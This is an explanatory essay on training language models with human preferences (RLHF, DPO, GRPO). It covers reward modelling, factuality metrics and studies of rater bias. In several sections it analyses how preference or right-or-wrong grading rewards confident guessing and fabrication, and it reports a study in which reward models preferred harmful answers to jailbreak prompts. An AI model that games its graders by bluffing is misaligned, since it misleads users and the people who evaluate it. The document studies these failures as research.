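# Training Language Models on Human Preferences for Helpfulness, Interestingness and Factual Accuracy Together

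## How preference optimisation works and how its results are measured

Preference optimisation trains a language model on judgements of which answer is better. Chatbot developers use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text. That earlier stage gives the model a broad knowledge of language and facts, and preference optimisation then guides it towards answers people prefer. The judgements come from raters, who compare or score answers, or from another language model that stands in for them. The two main families of methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO).

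*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives two possible answers to a question about the capital of Australia, "The capital of Australia is Sydney, its largest and most iconic city" and "Canberra." The first is wrong, but it is a complete, confident sentence with some colour, while the second is correct but bare. A rater might choose the first because they don't know the geography or because it looks more finished, and might choose the second because it is true or simply because it is short. The preference data records only which answer the rater chose, not why. Training uses only that record, so whatever mixture of correctness, detail, confidence and style influenced the rater will influence the model too. Whether one procedure can make a model better at following instructions, more interesting and more accurate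 at the same time therefore depends a good deal on what goes into the record.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The process usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this first step for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that made the whole pipeline standard. The fine-tuned model then writes several answers to each of many prompts, and raters say which they prefer. Each comparison gives a preference pair, which is two answers to one prompt with a label for the better one. Ranking several answers at once saves raters effort, since ranking four answers gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36.

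Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred answer only has to be better than the alternatives, and that every answer in the comparison may be wrong.

Next comes the reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score, r. Developers fit it to the pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three gives about 95%. Fitting finds the scores that make the raters' choices most probable, by minimising the sum of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. If 73% of raters chose Sydney over Canberra, the best-fitting scores would put Sydney one point ahead even though it is the wrong answer, because the formula takes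 account only of which answer raters preferred.

Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the probabilities, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Each answer also gets only one score, which may be too little to represent several properties at once.

In the last step the language model practises writing answers that score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual goal as:

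maximise the average of r(answer) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The symbol π stands for the model in training and π_ref for a frozen copy of the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ by averaging log(π(answer)/π_ref(answer)) over answers that the new model writes. The second term therefore penalises the new model for moving away from the starting model's behaviour, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on a limited range of answers, and its scores become unreliable outside that range. It also stops the new model from giving the same high-scoring answer to every prompt.

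This goal has an exact solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to

π_ref(answer) · e^(r(answer)/β)

A made-up example shows how much the result depends on β. Suppose the starting model writes Canberra 99 times for every Sydney, and the reward model scores Sydney one point higher. With β at 1, the ideal new model still favours Canberra by about 36 to 1. With β at 0.1, it favours Sydney by about 220 to 1. A larger β gives more protection against a mistaken reward, but it also makes it harder for a good reward to correct the starting model's errors.

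DPO aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turn the formula around, so that the reward becomes β · log(π(answer)/π_ref(answer)) plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards, so that quantity cancels. For a pair in which raters preferred A to B, what remains is the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β · log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β · log(π(B)/π_ref(B)))

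Training pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected one down, both relative to the starting model, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. The loss depends only on the gap between these two changes. Lambert notes that both answers can therefore become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further, and that researchers suspect the lost probability goes to answers outside the training data. That would be a problem for accuracy, because no rater has looked at those answers.

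Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of answer pairs, often written by an earlier version of the model or by other models. Online reinforcement learning scores new answers from the current model during training. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt (64 in the original work), scores them, subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. Training then makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If two answers out of four score 1 and two score 0, their adjusted scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four score the same, the model learns nothing from that prompt. Online training can catch falsehoods that the model has only just begun to produce, which a fixed set of pairs is unlikely to contain. The score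 can come from anything that returns a number, including an automatic fact-checker, so the method does not have to depend on a rater's overall choice. GRPO keeps the KL penalty as a separate term in its loss, though according to Lambert many developers of reasoning models now switch it off.

### The properties that training is meant to improve

Instruction following is the easiest property to assess, at least when the instruction is concrete. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence begins with the letter g. A program can check the letters but not whether the poem is good. Helpfulness is broader, and Ouyang and colleagues include in it inferring what the user wanted when the prompt is unclear. They concede that raters may guess wrong because they did not write the prompts.

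Style covers length, layout, tone and how confident an answer sounds. Interestingness is whether the answer holds a reader's attention. The two overlap, but a neatly formatted answer can be dull, and a surprising idea can hold attention even when the prose is clumsy. Neither has a reference to check against, so researchers measure both by asking people or a model that imitates human judgements.

Factuality has two parts, precision and coverage, and *Beyond Precision* (2026) considers both. Factual precision is the share of an answer's checkable claims that are correct or supported. Coverage, which the paper calls factual recall, is how much of the relevant information the answer contains. A model that described Canberra in one true sentence would have perfect precision but almost no coverage. A training method can raise either at the expense of the other, so anyone reading a claim of better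 "factuality" needs to check which one improved.

The word "hallucination" covers at least two different failures. One is closed-domain hallucination, which is content absent from the text that the user supplied, such as a fact added to a summary. The other is a false claim about the world, which is wrong whatever the user supplied. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and the user asks where the Games took place according to the document. Answering "Paris" would be a hallucination with respect to the document even though it is true of the world, while "Mars" would be faithful to the document but false.

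Bang and colleagues would narrow the term further. They call a conflict with the user's text an intrinsic hallucination and a conflict with the training data an extrinsic one. On that definition, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host, even though the answer is out of date. They object that much of the literature uses the word for any false claim. The looser usage seems more practical for judging a training method, since an outdated answer misleads a user about as much as an invented one. But knowing which kind of error a study counted matters more. The choice of definition "directly shapes what a benchmark measures" (*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, 2026), and studies that report less hallucination have often measured only one kind. Closed-domain errors are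 easier to count because the rater already has all the evidence. A model that makes fewer of them in summaries may still make as many mistakes when it answers from memory.

### What each measure captures and misses

The most common measure of overall quality is the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers one model's answers to another's. Chaduvula and colleagues leave out ties and divide wins by wins plus losses. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard automate the comparison. Each uses a language model to judge answers to a fixed list of prompts against a set of baseline answers. Arena-Hard's prompts are deliberately difficult.

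Like the rater's choice between Sydney and Canberra, a win rate records which answer won but not why. Automatic judges also add their own biases. Lambert mentions a preference for longer answers and for text that resembles the judge's own, and AlpacaEval has a variant that adjusts for length. What a win rate means also depends on what the judge was asked. Chaduvula and colleagues asked theirs to score factual reliability, so their win rate means something quite different from AlpacaEval's.

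The standard way to measure the accuracy of long answers is to check each claim separately. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) split an answer into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and checked each one against a chosen source. They tested models on biographies, using Wikipedia as the source. An answer's score is the share of its atomic facts that the source supports, and a model's score is the average across prompts, excluding any it declined to answer.

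FActScore therefore measures precision and ignores coverage. A model can raise its score by writing less or by declining the hard prompts, as Min and colleagues acknowledge. Every fact counts equally, so a wrong birthplace lowers the score no more than a wrong middle name does. A true statement that is missing from Wikipedia counts as unsupported. Checking facts one at a time also misses false impressions that they create together. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph about a man named Dick Hanley in which Wikipedia supports every claim, so it scores 100%. But the name is ambiguous, and a reader with no background could wrongly conclude that he was a swimmer who died in 1970.

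VeriScore, introduced in *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), addresses some of these problems. It extracts only verifiable claims, so it can handle answers that mix fact with advice or opinion. *VeriFastScore* (2025) explains that a verifiable claim describes a single event or state that a reliable outside source could confirm. VeriScore checks these claims against search results instead of Wikipedia alone. It also gives some credit for the number of supported claims, using a formula that *Only Say What You Know* (2026) sets out. Precision, P, is the share of claims that are supported. Recall, R, is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1, where K is the median number of supported claims in answers from all the models being compared. The score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

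With K at 20, an answer with two claims, both correct, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, which gives an F1 of 0.18. An answer with 30 claims, 24 of them correct, has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.89. FActScore would rank the first answer higher. But VeriScore's recall counts every supported claim, relevant or not, so a model can raise its score by padding an answer with easy, true claims until it reaches K. *Beyond Precision* uses a stricter test, comparing the answer with a list of facts that retrieved documents show to be relevant to the question. VeriScore also ignores unverifiable content, so a misleading opinion doesn't lower the score.

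TruthfulQA is an older, widely used set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In its usual form, the test adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the words of each listed answer and takes the highest total as the model's choice, so the model doesn't write anything. Bang and colleagues examined the benchmark with one large model, Llama-3.1-405B, and judged that more than 200 of the answers marked wrong, about a quarter of the test, could have been factually correct. This is partly because an option can win when its tone suits the model. The answer key is also flawed. For example, it lists the author of "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar" as unknown, and a model loses the point if it mentions the usual attribution to Freud, even while noting the lack of solid evidence. The questions have also leaked into training data. Even without these faults, the test concerns popular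 errors, and a model could do well on it while inventing details about obscure people.

Short factual questions that allow "I don't know" as an answer come closest to testing whether a model can distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. SimpleQA grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and reports both the share correct overall and the share correct among those attempted. On a set of 100 questions, a model that answers all of them and gets 50 right scores 50% on both measures. A model that answers only 50 and gets 45 right scores 45% overall and 90% on attempted questions. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so reporting only one of the figures involves an unstated assumption about that harm.

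Bang and colleagues add questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented Hong Kong bookshop named Storyhouse, and count how often a model answers as if they were real. A model that refused every question would get a perfect score, so the test must be paired with questions the model ought to be able to answer. One-line answers are also weak evidence of accuracy over several paragraphs, where a model has to choose which facts to include and an early mistake can lead to later ones.

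## What theory says a single preference score can carry

A reward model r(x, y) scores an answer y given a prompt x, so it can weigh properties differently for different prompts. The same invented detail can earn a high score in a short story and a low one in a biography. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, divides requests into those that supply a text and expect an answer grounded in it, those that seek facts from the model's own knowledge, and those that want something creative. A single reward model could score the first kind for faithfulness, the second for truth and the third for originality. The conflict is harder to resolve when the more interesting of two answers to the same factual question is also the less accurate one.

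### When a weighted sum is enough

Suppose every answer has one score for accuracy and another for interest, and a developer combines them into a single reward, such as 0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × interest. If the developer cares only about averages over many answers, and the model can randomise freely, combining the scores rules out no trade-off on the Pareto front, because each one maximises the reward for some choice of weights.

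The reason is that any two models can be mixed. If a coin toss decides which of them answers each prompt, the average accuracy and average interest are halfway between those of the two models, and a biased coin can reach any other point on the straight line between them. The set of achievable averages therefore contains the line between any two of its points. This makes the set convex, so its outer edge has no dents. At each point on the Pareto front, there is then a straight line that touches the set and has the whole set on one side. The slope of that line gives the weights on accuracy and interest.

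The result comes from research on reinforcement learning with several objectives. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that for randomised policies the achievable averages form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and a finite number of corners. In *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026), each corner corresponds to a policy without randomness, and with K objectives, a mixture of at most K of these policies can reach any point on the front. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) uses the same step as the developer above, combining several rewards with a set of weights to get an ordinary problem with one reward.

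The theorem's reliance on averages matters when someone asks a question only once. Suppose the question has three possible answers. One is accurate but dull, scoring 1 for accuracy and 0 for interest. Another is gripping but false, scoring 0 and 1. The third is a compromise that scores 0.4 on each. Neither extreme beats the compromise on both properties, but a weighted sum never selects the compromise. With any weights that add up to 1, the compromise scores 0.4 and one of the extremes scores at least 0.5. The theorem still holds because an even mixture of the extremes averages 0.5 on each property, which is better than 0.4. But the person asking gets either the dull answer or the false one, and might well have preferred the compromise.

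The guarantee also requires a model that can represent every mixture. A real model has a fixed number of parameters, so the Pareto front of the averages it can achieve may curve inward in places. Weighted sums miss the outcomes there, as *gTLO* (2022) points out. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) examines, for each class of policies separately, whether weighted sums reach every Pareto-optimal policy in it.

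The guarantee also doesn't cover a demand such as "no error in any answer". A model that makes one mistake in every ten-claim answer has an average factual precision of 90%, and so does a model that writes nine flawless answers followed by one in which all ten claims are wrong. But only the second produces any error-free answers, nine in every ten. For goals that aren't weighted sums, *gTLO* distinguishes applying the goal to the average result from averaging it over individual results, because the two can differ. A developer could instead score each answer 1 if it contains no errors and 0 otherwise. That would separate the two models, but a high enough score for interestingness could still outweigh an occasional error. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) uses thresholds instead, maximising one main objective while keeping the others above a chosen level.

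Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that suitable weights exist. Raters who give one overall judgement set the weights implicitly, and those weights may not be the ones a developer wants.

### How optimisation magnifies a small lead

The previous section gave the solution to the usual training goal without deriving it. The derivation is short. For one prompt, training maximises

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

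where the sums run over all possible answers. Write the solution as π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. Putting this into the goal leaves

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the model being trained. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the optimal policy.

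Suppose the starting model writes two answers equally often. One is vivid and wrong, with a reward of 0.6, and the other is plain and right, with a reward of 0.4. A weighted sum that puts 0.6 on vividness and 0.4 on accuracy could produce these rewards. After training, the odds in favour of the wrong answer are e^(0.2/β) to 1. The model gives the wrong answer 60% of the time when β is 0.5, 88% when β is 0.1, and 98% when β is 0.05.

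Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if the vivid answer scores 0.2 higher, raters choose it only 55% of the time. When the two answers start out equally likely, the trained model's odds of giving the vivid answer are the raters' odds of choosing it raised to the power 1/β. A β of 1 would reproduce the raters' 55%, and a lower β would raise the model's percentage above that.

If slightly more careful raters moved the lead to the correct answer, the same training at β = 0.1 would produce the correct answer 88% of the time. A modest improvement in the labels can therefore have a large effect, as can a modest bias towards lively prose. The weights are also hard to tune finely, because raising the weight on accuracy from 0.4 to 0.6 is enough to take the model from mostly wrong to mostly right. Real training only approaches the exact optimum, so these percentages indicate the direction and rough size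 of the effect.

### Raters who disagree for unrecorded reasons

The reward model gets the same data whether a 55% preference comes from raters who all find the choice close or from a group in which 55% are certain that one answer is better and 45% are certain that the other is.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is, which property they focused on and what they knew. They prove that the standard method of fitting a reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to fit any set of scores.

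A Borda count, which ranks answers by their average win rate, can pick an answer that loses a head-to-head vote. Suppose 60% of raters check facts and 40% go by style, and they compare a plain correct answer, a vivid wrong one and a dull wrong one. The fact-checkers rank the correct answer first and, since the other two are both wrong, the vivid one second. The others rank the vivid answer first, the dull one second and the correct one last. The correct answer beats each rival 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. The vivid answer wins only 40% of its comparisons with the correct answer but all of those with the dull one, so its average is 70%. It gets the highest reward even though most raters prefer the correct answer. If the dull answer is removed, the correct answer comes first.

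Comparisons also leave out how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for US college applicants that could mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather read something else. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the 80% with high incomes each lose 1 point from the mention and the 20% with low incomes each gain 10. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 1.2 points, yet 80% of the comparisons go against it. A few raters who recognise a dangerous medical error would likewise be outvoted by people who mildly prefer the more readable answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to strong preferences could hand control to whoever has the most extreme ones. Under a Borda count, raters can also gain influence by misreporting what they prefer.

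Even when annotators disagree, the reward model ranks answers in the same order as average utility if the deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Ordinary carelessness might come close to meeting this condition, but a tendency to overlook mistakes in confident prose would not, because it favours some answers over others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

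They tested the idea on a public dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and honesty and the other half for harmlessness. The data given to the reward model didn't indicate which standard applied to each pair. They counted how often a reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

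| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of the helpfulness but only part of the safety. Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each answer, and ranked answers by the bottom of the range. The better of their two versions preferred the harmful answer 13.4% of the time and agreed with raters on helpfulness 66.2% of the time. Some of the conflict could therefore be detected from the pairs alone, without a record of which standard each rater had used. But the experiment concerned harm, and its raters were following two different instructions. Raters who fail to notice a factual error may not leave such clear evidence in the pairs.

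The parallel with voting is also imperfect. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a language model can write an enormous range of related answers, and the model changes as developers collect more data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits this objection to Dai and Fleisig. Because of these differences, the Borda count describes the tendency well but is a less certain guide to what a particular trained model will do. Lambert adds that another voting rule wouldn't remove every problem, because impossibility theorems in social choice theory show that no rule satisfies every reasonable standard of fairness at once.

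### Errors that raters miss

Even raters who agree completely, and who all want the truth, can penalise only the errors they notice. The following is an illustration with invented rewards. A right answer earns 1, an error that the rater detects costs c, and "I don't know" earns 0. An error that the rater misses looks like a right answer, so it also earns 1. If the model has a probability p of being right and the rater catches a share d of errors, the average reward for answering is

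p + (1 − p) · [(1 − d) − c · d] = 1 − (1 − p) · d · (1 + c)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when p is greater than 1 − 1/(d · (1 + c)).

If c = 3 and the rater catches every error, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If the rater catches 40% of errors, that threshold drops to 37.5%. If the rater catches only 25%, the threshold is zero, and the model does best by always answering.

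A developer who knew that raters catch 40% of errors could compensate by raising the penalty from 3 to 9, which brings the threshold back to 75%. But the detection rate varies from question to question. With a penalty of 9, a topic on which raters catch 80% of errors would have a threshold of 87.5%, and the model would withhold many answers that are probably right. On an obscure topic where raters catch 10%, the model should still always guess, and models are most likely to be wrong on obscure topics. How much this matters in practice depends on how often real raters miss errors, which researchers have measured directly.

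### Schulman's argument that imitation teaches guessing

The case for expecting preference training to reduce hallucination owes much to a talk that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave in April 2023. Goldberg's essay is the fullest written version. The argument starts from supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people. If the model has already learned the fact in an answer, imitation teaches it to use what it has learned. If it hasn't, at best it memorises one more fact, and at worst it learns to give specific, confident answers without the knowledge to support them. The people writing the answers can't avoid this because nobody has a list of the facts the model has learned.

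Leo Gao had made a similar argument in 2021, in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, and pointed out that, conversely, a model that imitates someone less knowledgeable learns to express doubt about things it could have answered. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Schulman expected the problem to affect small models that learn from ChatGPT's answers, since ChatGPT has more facts to draw on. He also thought imitation could teach a model how to express uncertainty but not when to do so.

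Reinforcement learning differs from imitation because the model writes its own answers and then receives a score. Invented answers are usually wrong and score badly, so over time the model should do better by relying on what it knows and abstaining otherwise. Goldberg counts any method that uses an external score as reinforcement learning. By the same reasoning, DPO should share the weakness of imitation when another model wrote the preferred answers, because it raises the probability of claims that the model being trained may have no basis for.

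Schulman's argument assumes that a model has some internal indication of whether it knows an answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested something close to this in ten models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Before a model wrote anything, they measured how far its score for the most likely first word of an answer exceeded its score for the most likely first word of an admission of ignorance. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, this margin was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. A small classifier trained on selected internal activations correctly decided whether to answer 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did by default. The models therefore contained useful information that their default behaviour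 did not use, and a reward could correct that kind of fault. But the unanswerable questions either had no definite answer or lacked a necessary document, and recognising such questions is different from recognising that one doesn't know an obscure person's birthday.

Several readers of Goldberg's essay were unconvinced. One pointed out that in OpenAI's own InstructGPT results, the model trained only by imitation hallucinated less than the models trained with human feedback. Another replied that this held only for the largest model. A further objection was that Schulman seemed to mean light fine-tuning that leaves the model's stored knowledge unchanged, whereas training all the parameters might teach it the new facts. Researchers have since tested this last point by training models on unfamiliar facts.

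The argument also depends on the reward more than its conclusion suggests. Goldberg wants a high reward for correct answers, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for errors, and warns that this is hard to get right. An ordinary preference label has no such scale. It ranks abstention above a wrong answer only if the rater does, and the rater has to spot the error first. The reward also can't reinforce "I don't know" if the model never says it, so Goldberg suggests teaching the phrase by imitation first, though too much imitation could make the model abstain when it needn't.

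### Kalai and colleagues on right-or-wrong grading

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training after pretraining often encourages guessing. They first explain why errors arise in pretraining, when the model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one person's birthday from anyone else's. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contains no errors.

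Later training could correct this by teaching the model to abstain. But developers choose among models by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Under that rule, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, however uncertain the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined were graded this way. The tenth was graded by a language model with a scoring guide, which might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

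The rule is the missed-error formula with no penalty and perfect detection. It gives the same average reward as a penalty of 3 with raters who catch a quarter of errors. A developer who tries to punish mistakes can therefore create the same incentives as an ordinary exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

Their remedy is to tell the model the penalty for a mistake. If the instructions say to answer only when more than t confident, a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points, which is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up published in *Nature*, tested this on 4,326 short factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The safeguard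 reduced errors but also lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, with Gemini falling from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had a reason to reject it. Once the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score.

The same experiment complicates the explanation, because all four models without the safeguard scored below zero when the prompt stated penalties of 3 and 9. They would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" every time. They did abstain more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Stating the rule in the prompt was not enough, which suggests that the habit has to change in training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training with a moderate reward for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger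 models.

It is less clear how far this applies to preference training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, arguing that rewarding length and confidence will push a model towards detailed fabrications. But a rater who compares two answers doesn't have to grade each one right or wrong, and can prefer an honest "I don't know" to a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite human feedback and DPO among the methods that have reduced hallucination. Their argument applies to preference training to the extent that raters treat an admission of ignorance as a failure.

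Another gap is that the original work is "entirely theoretical", as co-author Vempala says in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The *Nature* experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage one safeguard, but it doesn't measure how much hallucination in existing models comes from developers pursuing those scores. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state how confident they want a model to be, and that sorting responses into correct, incorrect and abstaining leaves out hedged or partly correct ones. For example, a model can leave doubtful claims out of a long biography without abstaining.

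### Limits of the score and limits of the labels

Some of these problems would remain even if raters caught every error and agreed on what mattered. A single average score couldn't enforce a rule that has to hold for every answer. It would also apply the same balance of accuracy and interest to everyone who typed the same question, whether for a pub quiz or a newspaper article. And with β set low, the model would almost always give one answer even if it scored only slightly higher than the others. Separate scores, thresholds or a stronger KL penalty could help with these problems.

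None of them would help a rater who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia. That rater would give the wrong answer high marks for both accuracy and interest, even when scoring them separately. If raters catch 40% of errors, a separate accuracy score with a penalty of 3 still rewards the model for answering when its confidence is above 37.5%, and only better checking changes that. Developers also have to decide how to reward "I don't know", however many scores they use.

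Scoring accuracy and style separately resolves only some disagreements among raters. It helps when raters know the same facts but weigh accuracy and style differently, because the developer can then choose the weights. If raters disagree because only some of them know the facts, they will still disagree about the accuracy score. An experiment that splits the score but keeps the same labels therefore tests something different from one that corrects the labels but keeps a single score, and success in one is little evidence that the other would succeed.

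## Studies of what raters reward and what they miss

A rater can choose a false answer because they missed the error or because they cared more about something else in the answer. To study this, many researchers search existing preference data for features, such as length, that go with high ratings. These analyses cover tens of thousands of real judgements, but they can't show that length itself swayed the rater, because a longer answer may also be more complete. Other researchers deliberately change an answer's style and compare raters' verdicts with a more careful check for errors. Others have people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF to test whether the training makes mistakes harder to spot.

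### Length, lists and refusals

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Each participant held about six conversations with chatbots. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers from 21 models, rated by 1,396 people.

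Chen and colleagues compared only answers that the same person had rated for the same prompt, so a generous rater or an easy question can't explain the results. They also adjusted for which model wrote the answer, where it appeared on the screen and the other text features they measured. They measured length as the logarithm of the word count, so going from 50 words to 100 counts as much as going from 100 to 200. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher. The same increase in lists and headings went with a score 1.93 points higher, and the same increase in refusals or disclaimers went with a score 2.14 points lower. Relevance to the prompt also went with a score 3.69 points higher, so raters weren't responding to appearance alone.

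These are associations, and raters may have scored a longer answer about how vaccines work more highly because it explained more. Chen and colleagues didn't measure whether answers were true. Their nearest substitute was the number of figures and capitalised words per 100 words, which counts an invented date the same as a correct one. The study therefore can't show whether raters rewarded length at the expense of accuracy. But participants tended to describe longer answers as more factual and informative, and that judgement had almost no relation to the density of figures and capitalised words.

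Even together, the features leave most of the variation in ratings unexplained. Model identity and answer position account for 19.5% of the variation within a conversation, and adding all 12 text features raises this to 25.6%. In later turns, participants compared two answers from the same model. Chen and colleagues predicted these choices from the average weights that participants as a group gave the features in the first turn, and were right for 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

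Fitting separate weights for each participant didn't help either. A model based on everyone's ratings correctly ordered 65.8% of unseen first-turn pairs, and adding a person's own weights lowered that by 0.02 percentage points. Participants seemed to differ in how much they rewarded length, but a handful of conversations per person was too few to measure individual taste. Correcting each rater's bias separately would require many more ratings from each person.

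### Why some studies find only a small effect of length

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found a much weaker pattern in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of about 169,000 pairs of answers. The preferred answers were 2.87 words longer on average, a difference they call a modest bias.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because an average difference in length doesn't determine how often the longer answer wins. If the two answers in every pair differ by 10 words, the preferred answer is 2.87 words longer on average when the longer one wins 64% of the time. If they differ by 100 words, the same average means that the longer one wins only 51% of the time. Oprea and Bâra found that most pairs in HH-RLHF are close in length, so raters seldom had a large difference to respond to.

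Their figure is also an unadjusted average. HH-RLHF mixes pairs judged for helpfulness with pairs judged for harmlessness, and a preference for short refusals in the harmlessness pairs could partly cancel out a preference for long explanations in the helpfulness pairs. PRISM, by contrast, compares answers from different models, some of which write much more than others. When its participants compared two answers from the same model, the association with length was only 1.84 points.

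In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to predict which answer people preferred from the difference in length alone. They measured how much knowing that difference reduced the model's uncertainty, where one bit would mean perfect prediction of an even choice. Length provided 0.066 bits for votes on Reddit comments but only 0.037 for the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, so the size of the effect depends on the dataset. The full text of the Reddit comments provided only 0.117 bits, so length alone supplied more than half of what the model could learn from them.

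Zhang and colleagues also trained a model with DPO on the Reddit data after removing every pair in which one comment was at least twice as long as the other. Its answers averaged 56.6 words, compared with 108.8 for a model trained on all the pairs, and it predicted people's preferences almost as well. The filter cut the dataset from 199,000 pairs to 110,000, so the models also differed in how much data they were trained on. Still, this is fairly direct evidence that training on pairs with large length differences makes a model wordier. It doesn't explain why Reddit users voted for the longer comments.

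### Features that researchers did not choose in advance

Chen and colleagues could find only the effects of features they had chosen in advance. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found features automatically with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that turns the long list of numbers representing a text into a short list of active features. They trained it on the difference between the two answers in each pair. About four of 32 possible features were active in a typical pair. A language model then described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis".

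Across seven datasets, these features achieved on average 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the work covering six datasets, reported that five to ten concepts accounted for much of what could be predicted from the texts' numerical representations. A few simple descriptions can therefore provide much of a reward model's predictive ability, though reward models are themselves far from perfect at predicting raters' choices.

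After adjusting for length, Movva and colleagues found that expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question was associated with a win rate 14 percentage points lower in HH-RLHF. On Reddit, a definitive, unqualified answer was associated with a win rate 8 points higher. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models, headings, lists and bold text were associated with a win rate 19 points higher, and refusals with a win rate 31 points lower.

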